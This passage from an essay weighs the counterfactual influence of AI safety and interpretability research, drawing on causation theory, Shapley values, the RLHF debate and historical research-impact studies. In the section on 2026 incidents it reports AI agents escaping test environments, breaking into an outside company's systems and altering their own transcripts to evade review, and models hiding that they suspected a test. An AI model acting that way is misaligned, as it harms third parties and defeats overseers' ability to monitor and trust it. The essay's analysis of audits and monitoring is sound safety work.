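Potts wrote his essay in August 2025, a few months after the hidden-objective audit and several weeks before the release of Sonnet 4.5. He defends the field using a broad sense of "interpretability", which lets him claim an impressive record. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for visualising an image classifier to build a better one. Work on induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier use of the current word and predict the word that followed it, led to better designs for a rival type of network. Research on how language models keep track of word order led to ways for them to process much longer texts.

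All of these made AI more capable. For safety, Potts sets a harder test. GPT-4o's flattery could have been his success story if a mechanistic analysis had traced it to particular weights or activations, or had warned of it in advance. The hidden-objective audit doesn't meet this test either, because Marks and colleagues had planted the problem that the teams found. Potts's statement in August 2025 that he had no success story was reasonable if "success story" is understood in this narrow sense.

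In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and a co-author argued in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the returns from the field were "roughly nonexistent" after more than a decade. Some of their examples are damaging. One popular method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly drive a classifier's decision, but its output hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random numbers. DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model did one task, and their explanation held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

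Hendrycks and his co-author also argue that any short explanation of a large model must leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, a billion times less. The argument is persuasive for explanations of a whole model, but weaker for narrow questions, such as whether a model is treating a situation as a test, which may have short answers. The Sonnet 4.5 audit gives some support to both sides, because a single direction was enough to change the model's behaviour, but the size of the change depended on the test.

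Potts and Hendrycks agree about the safety record of work on circuits but give opposite advice. Potts would make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, while Hendrycks would reduce the money and attention it receives. Their disagreement is again partly about labels. Hendrycks favours representation engineering, a "top-down" approach that finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. He helped develop it and credits it with making models more honest and harder to attack. By that description, subtracting a steering vector from Sonnet 4.5 was representation engineering. The audit would then be a success for Hendrycks's approach and would not count against his claim about mechanistic interpretability. Under Potts's wide definition, it is an interpretability success of the kind Potts said was missing.

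### How far the verdict still holds

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, because it was disappointed with its own and others' progress. It now chooses problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and judges its work by proxy tasks, practical tests that stand in for the real goal, such as finding an objective that someone has hidden in a model. The team advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, including reading a model's written reasoning, and to limit open-ended exploration to a fixed period, ideally two weeks, before testing its value on a task.

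The team accepts that this is broader than mechanistic interpretability and thinks the name is unimportant. That is sensible advice for choosing projects, but assigning credit requires knowing which name applies. If interpretability researchers turn to prompting and reading transcripts, a count of safety successes by interpretability teams will rise even if nobody learns anything new about model internals.

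Anthropic's interpretability team has moved the same way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully, but now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of his reasons is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may stop being enough, which is the situation Potts wanted the field to prepare for. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

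Potts's verdict is now out of date for audits. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic's researchers attributed a misleading result partly to particular activations and published how misleading it might be. The 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6 comes closer to the warning Potts asked for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their text descriptions of activations to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Nobody could have found those cases by taking the model's answers at face value. The evidence comes from the tool's developers, though they confirmed it by other means.

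Both audits changed what Anthropic knew about its tests, but neither involved finding a harmful habit inside a model and then training it away. GPT-4o's flattery was a fault in a released product, and the equivalent success would be to catch such a fault by examining the model's internals before it reached users. Shone and Dunlap's result is closer to that kind of use. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap examined neurons and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which a developer would want to know before relying on one.

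The investigations of 2026 are a harder test because they concern what models actually did. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests because a misconfigured environment had connected them to the internet. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic blamed its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

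Lindsey says his team has put significant effort into investigating these incidents. He argues that understanding them often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability. This is a good argument because a developer would respond differently to a model that knew it was attacking a real company than to one that thought it was still in an exercise. But Lindsey is describing his own team's effort, and Anthropic had already described both faults in earlier system cards, so the diagnosis did not depend on discovering a new kind of problem inside the models.

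The investigators of a July 2026 security incident at OpenAI did not use interpretability tools. AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark there had escaped from their test environments and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two safety research organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a post on a personal blog, that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear in neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page one. METR's staff could not run the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own researchers.

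Henry sees this as a missed opportunity, and the agents' behavior supports him, since they had looked into how to fake or delete their own transcripts. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better ones that it had missed. Records of the agents' activations would have been much harder for them to fake. Yet Henry also quotes OpenAI's judgment that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. If OpenAI is right, reading what the agents had written would have been enough to stop them.

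## Judging what would have happened without the work

When OpenAI judged that its current monitor would have caught the agents a day before the break-in, it was describing something that never happened. So is anyone who says that a theorem, an experiment or a look inside a model made AI safer. Counterfactual influence can be written as a subtraction:

influence = value of the world − value of the world without the work

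Nearly all the disagreement is about what would have happened without the work. The philosopher David Lewis gave the counterfactual view of causation its modern form in *Causation* (1973), which describes a cause as "something that makes a difference" from what would have happened without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), he worked out what would have happened by keeping history as it was until just before the event, changing as little as possible to prevent the event, and letting the laws of nature determine what followed.

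For a research paper, this means that its authors do something else that year while everyone else keeps the skills, money, computers and interest in the subject that they really had. Lewis's comparison therefore rules out arguing that if nobody had written the paper, the field can't have been interested in the subject, so nobody else would have found the result either. That argument changes the past to explain the missing paper.

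### Where the simple test fails

Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time. Without either one, the world would still have had calculus from the other, so the test gives each of them zero credit. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, uses this case against the test, since zero credit for both can't account for something as valuable as calculus. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination. Lewis thought perfectly balanced cases were a poor way to judge a theory of causation, because people have no clear opinion about what the cause was.

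People have clear opinions about pre-emption, in which one cause acts before another can. Two assassins take aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, and B, seeing A pull the trigger, holds his fire. If A had not taken aim, B would have fired, so the death doesn't depend on A, although A plainly caused it. Lewis resolved this by looking at the steps in between. Once A's bullet is in the air, B has given up, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on A. Lewis counted any chain of such dependencies as causation, so A caused the death.

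Often, a theorist publishes a rule that an engineer was a few months from finding by experiment. The engineer reads the paper and stops looking, and the engineer's company uses the theorist's rule. The theorist caused that, but the company would soon have had the rule anyway.

Lewis's answer fails when nothing stops the second cause before the effect occurs. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Even when Suzy's rock is in mid-air, the bottle's breaking doesn't depend on it, because Billy's rock would break the bottle anyway. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) conceded that the simplest version of his analysis "breaks down in cases of redundant causation". He now asked whether small changes to the cause would have changed when and how the effect occurred. If Suzy had thrown a lighter rock, the bottle would have broken a little differently, whereas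 a lighter rock from Billy would have changed nothing.

This version gives a historian evidence to look for. If engineers adopted a paper's particular constants, or its mistakes, they probably got the idea from that paper and not from a rival who also had it. But the version also counts too many things as causes. Suppose rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The version counts the rain as a cause of the fire because it affects when the fire happens, but most people would say the rain caused only the delay. Similarly, a paper that brings an invention forward by a year may have caused only its earlier arrival.

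The simple test errs in the other direction when a result needs several contributors, because it gives each of them full credit. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, an essay defending the test, accepts this. If two judges on a panel of three vote for a debater, the debater and both judges are each responsible for the whole victory. That is reasonable as long as nobody adds their credit together. If three research groups were all necessary for one safeguard, a funder who adds up their reports will count it three times.

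### Sharing the credit

Suppose a safeguard is worth 1 and requires both engineering (E) and an idea. The idea could come from theory (T) or from tinkering (K), and both have produced it. Without E there would be no safeguard, so the simple test gives E a credit of 1. Without T the engineers would use K's version, and without K they would use T's, so T and K each get 0, even though the engineers needed the idea from at least one of them.

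The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, averages what each contributor adds over all the orders in which they could have joined. Here there are six orders. In E, T, K, theory completes the safeguard and gets the 1. In E, K, T, tinkering completes it. In the other four, an idea is already waiting when engineering arrives, so E completes it. The averages are 4/6 for E and 1/6 each for T and K. In general, with n contributors, contributor i gets

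φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every group that leaves out i, |S| is the number of members, and v is the value that a group could produce on its own. For theory, the only group that matters is E alone, and its weight is 1! · 1! / 3! = 1/6.

If the safeguard needs all three, the last to join always completes it, and each is last in a third of the orders.

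| Situation | Method | E | T | K | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and either idea | Simple test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E and either idea | Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| All three needed | Simple test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All three needed | Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Sempere likes the Shapley value partly because the shares always add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, and someone who never adds anything gets nothing. It is the only formula with these properties that also makes the credit for two projects combined equal the sum of the credit for each.

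He also thinks it leads to better decisions. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If Alice expects Bob to choose the joint project, her money adds 15 units there but only 10 elsewhere. Bob reasons the same way, so they fund the joint project and produce 15 units instead of 20. With Shapley values, each would get credit for only 7.5 units from the joint project, so both choose the separate projects.

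This works only while both are still deciding. Once Bob has paid, Alice's money does add 15 to the joint project. The philosopher Derek Parfit used a similar case, retold in Philosophy Now, to argue against dividing a total into shares. A hundred people will die unless all four available rescuers take part, but one of the four could instead save fifty people elsewhere alone. If that rescuer counts only a quarter share of the hundred, or 25 people, they will go to save the fifty, and the hundred will die.

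The Shapley value gives the right answer here if the calculation includes what the rescuer could do alone. She then adds 50 to any incomplete group and 100 if she completes the team. She joins last in a quarter of the possible orders, so her average is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 50 = 62.5, which is more than 50. Sempere's examples with charities include such outside options. The calculation depends on the value of groups that never form, such as this rescuer with two of the others.

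### Who counts, and what the combinations are worth

Shapley shares depend on how the contributors are listed. If the tinkerers in the example were two independent teams, each able to supply the idea, theory's share would fall from 1/6 to 1/12, though the theorists did nothing different. With n interchangeable sources of the idea, engineering gets n/(n + 1), because it completes the safeguard unless it joins first, and the sources split the rest equally. (Sempere guessed (n − 1)/n for a similar case of one employer and n applicants, but his own figures for two and three applicants fit n/(n + 1).) Adding necessary contributors also lowers theory's share. If the safeguard also needs chips and training data, theory completes it only when engineering, chips and data have all joined and tinkering has not. This happens in 1 in 20 orders, so theory's share is 1/20.

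Sempere describes the same effect. In his invented example, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity's share is 250,000 people. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share is about 45,000.

Philosophy provides no rule for where to stop adding contributors. Lewis counted every cause equally and thought people single out a few because of their interests. When flowers die because nobody watered them, people blame the gardener and not the Queen, although she didn't water them either. Similarly, few people asking whether theory or experiment produced a safeguard would list the chip maker, even though the safeguard needed the chips.

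A more serious difficulty is finding a value for each combination of contributors. *Shapley values an introductory example* divides 300 points among three card players, and the rules of the game determine what a smaller group's cards would have scored. Research has no such rules, and although three contributors can form eight possible groups, counting the empty one, we can observe the result of only one.

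Whether tinkering could have produced the safeguard without theory is usually the very thing in dispute. Let q be the probability that it could, and suppose that theory certainly could without tinkering. The simple test gives theory 1 − q. For the Shapley value, theory adds 1 in the order E, T, K, adds 1 − q in the orders E, K, T and K, E, T, and adds nothing in the rest, so its share is

(3 − 2q) / 6

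If q is 0.5, theory gets 0.5 by the simple test and 0.33 by Shapley. If q is 0.9, theory gets 0.1 by the simple test and 0.2 by Shapley. Two people who agree to use Shapley values can still disagree just as much about q. LawrenceC's remark that engineers could have reached mu-parameterization by experiment is a claim that q is close to 1. The Shapley value does limit how much this disagreement affects the credit, since it keeps theory's share between 1/6 and 1/2.

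Shapley values also don't depend on who did the work. Billy and Suzy could each have broken the bottle alone, so they get half the credit each, although Billy's rock hit nothing. Sempere says that if another organisation would have taken the place of the Iodine Global Network, a charity that promotes iodised salt, the charity's Shapley value is half the impact. The other half must then go to an organisation that did nothing. This makes Shapley values an odd basis for writing history or awarding prizes.

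The best method seems to depend on the decision. Someone deciding whether to fund one more theorist, with everyone else's plans settled, needs the simple test of what would happen without that theorist, and the right amount of credit may be zero. Funders who are planning together, or who want to add up the credit for several projects without double-counting, have a reason to use Shapley values. A historian who asks where an idea came from needs the actual chain of events.

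### Multiple discovery and the value of time

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that, like Newton and Leibniz's calculus, several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they held that an invention doesn't depend on a single inventor and is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, though nobody can know it in advance.

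Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, the discoveries that need explaining are those made only once. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that other scientists later made independently.

A list of 148 multiple discoveries can't show how common they are, because nobody counted discoveries made by only one person or group in the same way. But publication also hides multiple discoveries, because scientists who read that someone else has solved their problem usually stop and leave no record of how close they were to solving it.

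AI safety has also had multiples, in which separate groups make much the same advance at about the same time. In 2023, two groups applied sparse autoencoders to language models. In late 2026, two groups published mathematical accounts of how traits spread during reinforcement learning, within about a month of each other.

If Merton is right, the simple test gives nearly every discoverer no credit in the long run. The usual reply is that the discoverer gets credit for the time gained. Suppose a safeguard prevents 50 serious failures a year, and a theorist's paper allows developers to introduce it in 2024 instead of 2026. From 2026 onwards, the outcome is the same with or without the paper, so the paper gets credit for preventing 2 × 50 = 100 failures. If developers use the safeguard for ten years, it prevents 500 failures, and the paper gets credit for a fifth of them.

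A head start can be worth much more if later work builds on it. A commenter on a forum post about discoveries imagined a science with one important discovery a year, each worth $1 billion a year and each impossible without the last. Making this year's discovery two years early would move the whole series forward by two years. In every later year the world would have two more discoveries in use, worth $2 billion, so the gain after ten years would be $20 billion. If only the first discovery had come early, the total gain would have been $2 billion.

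The larger figure is right only if nothing else delays the series. If the next discovery has to wait for faster computers, which would arrive at the same time anyway, the time gained is lost. Since much AI research has to wait for larger models, the smaller figure is often the safer estimate.

In the forum post *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, Wentworth (2024) looked for exceptions to Merton's rule. He argued that lists of multiples help predict where science will go anyway, but that researchers who want to make a difference should study discoveries that nobody else was close to making. His first four candidates were Claude Shannon's information theory, Einstein's special relativity, penicillin, and Louis Pasteur's work on germs.

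Shannon's work is a good candidate for an advance that others would not soon have made. The closest earlier work Wentworth knew of was about 20 years old and contained none of the central ideas. Einstein's work is a weaker candidate. Wentworth recalled that Henri Poincaré and Hendrik Lorentz had the mathematics two decades earlier without understanding what it meant, but Poincaré was still publishing on the subject in 1905, the year of Einstein's paper, so at least one rival was close.

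One reply to the post points out that such a case is hard to confirm. The best evidence that nobody else was close is that the discovery went unnoticed for a long time, as Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance did. But several scientists rediscovered those laws decades later, before his paper had much effect, so his work may have changed very little. Shannon's and Einstein's work was accepted quickly, which may mean that their fields were ready and a competitor never got the chance to publish. The commenter would be more persuaded if everyone in a small research community said they had been nowhere near the result, or if a lost proof turned up after 40 years and was still new to the field.

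Another commenter proposed a candidate from the theory of neural networks, Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to study models in which many parameter settings fit the data equally well. The commenter knew of nobody else who was developing the same mathematics. One supporter called the theory the first highly accurate model of how broad a network's good solutions are, while a critic replied that it doesn't show why networks make good predictions on new data. So this may be work that nobody else would have done and whose value is still unclear. Unclear value and a lack of competitors may go together, since an obviously useful idea attracts other researchers.

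### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most important safety technique whose counterfactual influence researchers have debated in detail. Paul Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he explains why he thinks the work was worth doing. His reasons for starting it were theoretical only in a broad sense. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people judge its actions and train it towards the ones they rate highly, and he expected this to fail eventually in ways worth studying.

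According to Christiano, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical. The first experiments worked surprisingly well, but an early trial on language models in mid-2017 didn't look worth scaling up. Geoffrey Irving's team at OpenAI completed a first project on language models in 2019, and others turned the method into a product. Christiano credits the early work with dealing with the basic problem so that researchers could study harder ones, and with building tools that more ambitious proposals need.

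Some safety researchers thought the work did harm, because it made AI systems more profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous ones. Christiano replied that the method mattered little to companies' earnings at the time, and that as it became more important, it was also "increasingly overdetermined" that someone would have developed it.

This defence reduces the credit along with the blame. If other people would soon have trained chatbots on human feedback, the early work neither brought dangerous systems much closer nor made chatbots much safer in the long run. Its remaining benefit is the head start it gave safety researchers, and Christiano concedes that they couldn't use all of it. In the comments, he says the most compelling argument against his work's impact is that most of the follow-up research did not work well on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and succeeded only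 later, so researchers could have waited. He had expected some of those methods to work on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need.

Sempere would limit the appeal to overdetermination. He imagines ten people who each release a copy of a harmful AI model, when the first release alone does all the damage. Under the simple test, nobody is to blame, because the other nine would have caused the damage anyway. Under the Shapley value, each person gets a tenth of the blame, and Christiano's team would likewise share responsibility for both the harm and the benefit.

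A critic in the comments rejected the premise. ChatGPT had just become an enormous success, and the critic thought human-feedback training was nearly the only difference between it and GPT-3. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI capabilities and attributed most of its success to human feedback. The critic also didn't think others were bound to develop the method anyway, since no company except Anthropic, which largely consisted of former OpenAI staff, had set up its own version.

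DeepMind had published Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback, in September 2022, but Irving had moved there by then, so it isn't an independent case either. Christiano's evidence for a substitute was John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT and would have done the same or something equally good. The critic was unimpressed, because Schulman worked at the same company and shared the safety motivation. The demand for an independent case was sensible, because rivals who learned the method from the people whose influence is in question can't show what would have happened without them.

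The dispute over the $10 billion shows how estimates of influence can go wrong. Christiano objected that if ChatGPT got that much credit, so would OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and many other things, and their combined effects would far exceed the investment to be explained. Another commenter noted that credit adding up to more than the total is not always an error, since two founders who each needed the other both get credit for the whole company. Christiano later added a point in the critic's favour, that variances add up rather than effect sizes. If total investment typically varies by $100 billion across possible histories, a hundred independent factors could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

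The two then realized they had meant different things by investment. The critic guessed that the total for 2023 was $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano had already suggested asking how much money was invested earlier than it would have been, and how much earlier. He guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. For his own work on human feedback and early language models at OpenAI, Christiano's "wild" guess was a few days. These guesses come from people with a stake in the answer, but putting them in weeks made the remaining disagreement clear.

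Evidence about what the next best method could do was also hard to interpret. Christiano compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and saw only modest differences. OpenAI had trained 003 with a reward model and 002 with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. But commenters pointed out that the examples for 002 were the model's own answers that human reviewers had rated highest. Both models therefore used human feedback, so comparing them doesn't show how well a model would do without it. The method used for 002 may also have come partly from the same research.

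Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, seemed to offer a better test in February 2023. Based on another writer's guesses, the critic believed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best technique, and called it "economically unviable" because it behaved so badly. Others replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it poorly. Sydney repeated itself in a way that earlier models without reinforcement learning did not, and its access to web search gave hostile users new ways to manipulate it. If Microsoft did train it poorly, Sydney is weak evidence of how well a determined company would have done with the same technique.

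### Methods and their baselines

The argument about Sydney was about whether human feedback works better than the best available substitute, while the argument about Schulman was about whether anyone would have developed the method without Christiano and his colleagues. The answers can differ, as they do for calculus, which was far better than what mathematicians had before it but would have arrived almost as soon without Newton.

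A method's advantage is easier to measure, because researchers can test the substitutes. The obvious substitutes for influencing what a language model writes are to prompt it or fine-tune it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, reports that both often outperform interpretability methods on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark. The paper's checklist for interpretability research includes beating such baselines.

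Credit for time gained also depends on the baseline. The safeguard that arrived two years early prevented 50 failures a year, so the paper behind it got credit for 100. If developers could have prevented 40 of those 50 in the meantime by adding a sentence to the model's instructions, the safeguard prevented only 10 more a year than that method would have, and the paper's credit falls to 20. If the simpler method would have prevented all 50, the paper gets no credit, however original it was.

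But a baseline has to do the same job as the method it is compared with. AxBench is good evidence against using interpretability tools to make a model follow an instruction it would have followed anyway. It is weaker evidence about an audit like Claude Sonnet 4.5's, where the aim was to stop the model from suspecting a test. A prompt assuring the model that the situation is real might itself make it suspicious. Orgad and colleagues also note that most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights and activations. An outside auditor who has only conversations to work with can't use them, even where they would work better than the baseline.

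Adoption alone doesn't answer either question, so the use of sparse autoencoders at a leading company is weak evidence of influence, though *Quick Paper Review* counts it in favour of toy models. A company may keep using a tool because its staff already know it, without having tested a cheaper one.

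## Attempts to measure the influence of research

In the 1960s, critics of the US Defense Department's research budget suggested that the department could get much of the science it needed from work that NASA and the National Science Foundation already funded. The department responded by tracing its weapons back to the ideas they used. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) reported the results.

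### Project Hindsight

Teams of the department's own scientists and engineers studied 20 weapons and other pieces of equipment, including a submarine-launched missile, a torpedo and a night-vision scope. Where they could, they compared each one with an earlier model that did much the same job, and looked for science or technology that the earlier model had not used. They asked a development engineer where an idea had come from, interviewed that source, and repeated the question until they reached the person who first had the idea. They recorded each new idea, together with the work of examining or testing it, as an "event". With about three months for each system, they documented 710 events, and estimated that a more thorough search might have found two or three times as many.

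The teams also divided basic research into directed research, in which a scientist starts from a stated problem and reports to whoever posed it, and undirected research, in which a scientist starts by observing some phenomenon and reports to other scientists. In a 1967 article in *Science*, Chalmers Sherwin, who had overseen the project, and Raymond Isenson, who directed it, reported that 9% of the events were science of any kind and that 0.3%, or about two of the 710 events, were undirected science.

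This was awkward for agencies that fund basic research. A 1966 draft called the contribution of recent undirected science "very small". After the National Science Foundation and the White House's science office expressed concern, the revised version said instead that recent science had contributed most when it was "oriented".

The study's design lowered the figure. The teams counted only work done after 1945, which left 14 years of research to count for the Hound Dog missile, which engineers had essentially finished developing by 1959. The Hindsight report found that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. The cut-off therefore excluded more undirected than directed work.

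Comparing each weapon with its predecessor also left out any science that both used. A similar study of AI safety might compare the post-training of this year's chatbot with last year's. It would credit new preference data and new tests, but not gradient descent or the idea of a reward model, because developers used both last year too.

Interviews miss knowledge that people take for granted. An engineer who explains where a guidance system came from is unlikely to mention Newton. The report acknowledges this and suggests that a major benefit of undirected research comes through what engineers learn as students. More than 90% of the contributors whose education the teams could establish had degrees in science or engineering.

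Finally, the teams counted every event once, regardless of its importance. Kreilkamp, a philosopher who worked at the National Science Foundation, criticised this, and the transistor illustrates the problem. The report singled out four groups of scientific events, including transistor technology, because so many weapons relied on them. According to the report, it is also doubtful that people who knew no wave mechanics could have invented the transistor. A count of events can't capture this claim about what would have happened without undirected physics.

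The department had also hoped to calculate the return on its research spending, but the teams found no satisfactory way to do it. Most advances contributed to several weapons, so the teams would have had to divide each advance's cost or value among them. The advances also worked in combination, so a weapon's improvement was not the sum of separate contributions. The teams could not have used Shapley values to divide the credit, because they had no estimate of what each combination of advances would have been worth.

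Hindsight did better at identifying who had paid for recent, specific ideas. Between 1946 and 1963 the Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other agencies spent about $6 billion. If weapons designers had drawn equally on all of this work, about 40% of their ideas would have come from research that the department had not funded. The actual share was 5%. The department concluded that it could not rely on others for the knowledge it needed. But its contractors knew its research best, so the figure doesn't show what they would have found elsewhere if they had looked. Similarly, an AI company's use of mostly in-house research doesn't show what it would have found elsewhere.

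### The National Science Foundation's reply

The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of research with no practical goal, commissioned its own study from the IIT Research Institute, which published it as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The study traced the history of five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping molecules in a frozen solid to study them).

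They put each event into one of three classes. Nonmission research sought knowledge without special regard for its use, mission-oriented research aimed at a specific application, and development turned the results into a product. About 70% of the events were nonmission research. The history of ferrites, for example, began with crystal chemistry in 1895 and passed through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism before computers that used them went on sale in the early 1950s.

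| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Cases | 20 military systems, mostly improvements on earlier ones | Five new civilian technologies |
| Period | From 1945 | From the 1850s |
| End of the search | The system's development | The technology's first introduction |
| Classifiers | Defense Department teams sharing one set of definitions | A separate team for each technology, with more discretion |
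| Share of research without a practical goal | 0.3% | About 70% |

Critics of Hindsight blamed its short period. The distribution of events in TRACES can be used to estimate how much that mattered. Suppose 70 of 100 events are nonmission research. About 70% of the nonmission events had already happened 20 years before the innovation, so a 20-year limit would leave 21 of them. Even if all 30 other events fell inside the limit, nonmission research would still be 21 of 51 events, or 41%. On these figures, the time limit explains less than half of the gap between 70% in TRACES and 0.3% in Hindsight.

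The definitions probably explain much of the rest. Hindsight's teams called research undirected only if they couldn't clearly identify it as part of a larger programme coordinated by an agency with a practical mission. The TRACES teams classified research by the researcher's motive. Work by a physicist in a Navy programme who was simply curious about magnetism could therefore count as nonmission research in TRACES and directed research in Hindsight. Hindsight's teams also counted the development of a new material as technology, whereas a TRACES team could have counted it as nonmission research if nobody yet had a use in mind.

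The choice of cases mattered too. A new missile that replaces an old one mostly needs better engineering, whereas the first video recorder was closer to its scientific origins. TRACES also stopped at each technology's introduction, so it left out the improvements engineers made afterwards, which were the kind of work Hindsight studied. Both studies could therefore be right about their own cases.

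The same choice arises in AI safety. A history of reinforcement learning from human feedback will include decades of research on learning from rewards, but an explanation of why one chatbot flatters users less than its predecessor may include little besides better training data and tests.

Each study's result suited its sponsor. This doesn't prove bias, but the sponsors had chosen cases and definitions that made such results likely. Later studies modeled on Hindsight kept its focus on weapons. Between 2004 and 2006, Chait, Lyons and colleagues studied four Army systems for Hindsight Revisited, including the Abrams tank and the Apache helicopter. They followed each system from conceptual design to full-scale production, an approach better suited to finding engineering advances than the much older science behind them.

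### Basic research in medicine

In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published an influential study of the same question in medicine. They asked physicians to list the most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease, and specialists voted for a top ten. With the help of consultants, Comroe and Dripps examined about 4,000 articles and judged 2,500 to be essential to those advances. Of the key articles, 62% reported basic research, and 41% were not clinically oriented, meaning that the researchers had expressed no interest in a disease, even in passing.

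These categories overlap. If 41% of the articles were not clinically oriented, 59% were. Since 62% were basic, at least 21% must have been both, assuming that the figures refer to the same articles. A physiologist who studied how lungs work in the hope of helping premature babies would be doing basic research by Comroe and Dripps's definition, but Hindsight's teams might well have called the same work directed.

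Richard Smith criticised the study in 1987 because Comroe and Dripps had not said how they chose the physicians, how many they had approached, or how they combined the specialists' votes. He called it "unscientific" and asked for bigger and better studies.

Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, re-examined Comroe and Dripps's method, using neonatal intensive care as their test, and concluded that, as reported, it was not "repeatable, reliable or valid". They also tried a new method, in which a panel of experts voted in rounds to choose five advances, including mechanical ventilation and replacement surfactant, a substance that helps premature babies' lungs to stay open. The researchers then searched a database for recent papers on each advance and kept the 5% that other papers had cited most. They collected all the papers that this first generation cited, again kept the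 most-cited 5%, and repeated the process to trace earlier research. After a time lag of about 17 years, between 2% and 21% of the research behind the advances was basic.

This method is much easier to repeat, but it replaced readers' judgment with rough substitutes. Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist, defended Comroe and Dripps in a 2010 post for Speaking of Research, a group that supports animal experiments. He pointed out that Grant and colleagues had classified each paper by the journal that published it. They gave *Immunology* as an example of a journal of "clinical investigation", although a commenter on the post noted that most of its papers report basic research. Ringach also wrote that about 40% of the papers in a generation fell into an "unknown" category. The original range would stand if none of those papers were basic research, but if all of them were, its top would rise from 21%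 to about 61%, almost exactly Comroe and Dripps's figure.

Grant and colleagues had warned readers against over-interpreting their results, and Grant later told Ringach that he had come to think the classification was "too crude". Neither study gives a reliable percentage. Comroe and Dripps had people read the papers but did not explain their selection well enough for others to repeat it. Grant and colleagues explained theirs, but an automatic search can find only the influence that scientists recorded in their references, and it favours highly cited papers over important ones.

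Neither method addresses the harder question of whether an advance would have happened without a given article. Calling an article essential implies that it would not have. Comroe and Dripps's consultants made 2,500 such judgments by reading and had no way to check whether another laboratory would soon have published the same result.

The case of Comroe and Dripps also shows how hard it is to trace the influence of a single paper. Supporters of basic research often cited their study, and British research councils raised spending on basic research from £444 million in 1991/92 to £769 million in 1998/99. Grant and colleagues still thought it would be difficult to argue that the study had directly caused the increase.

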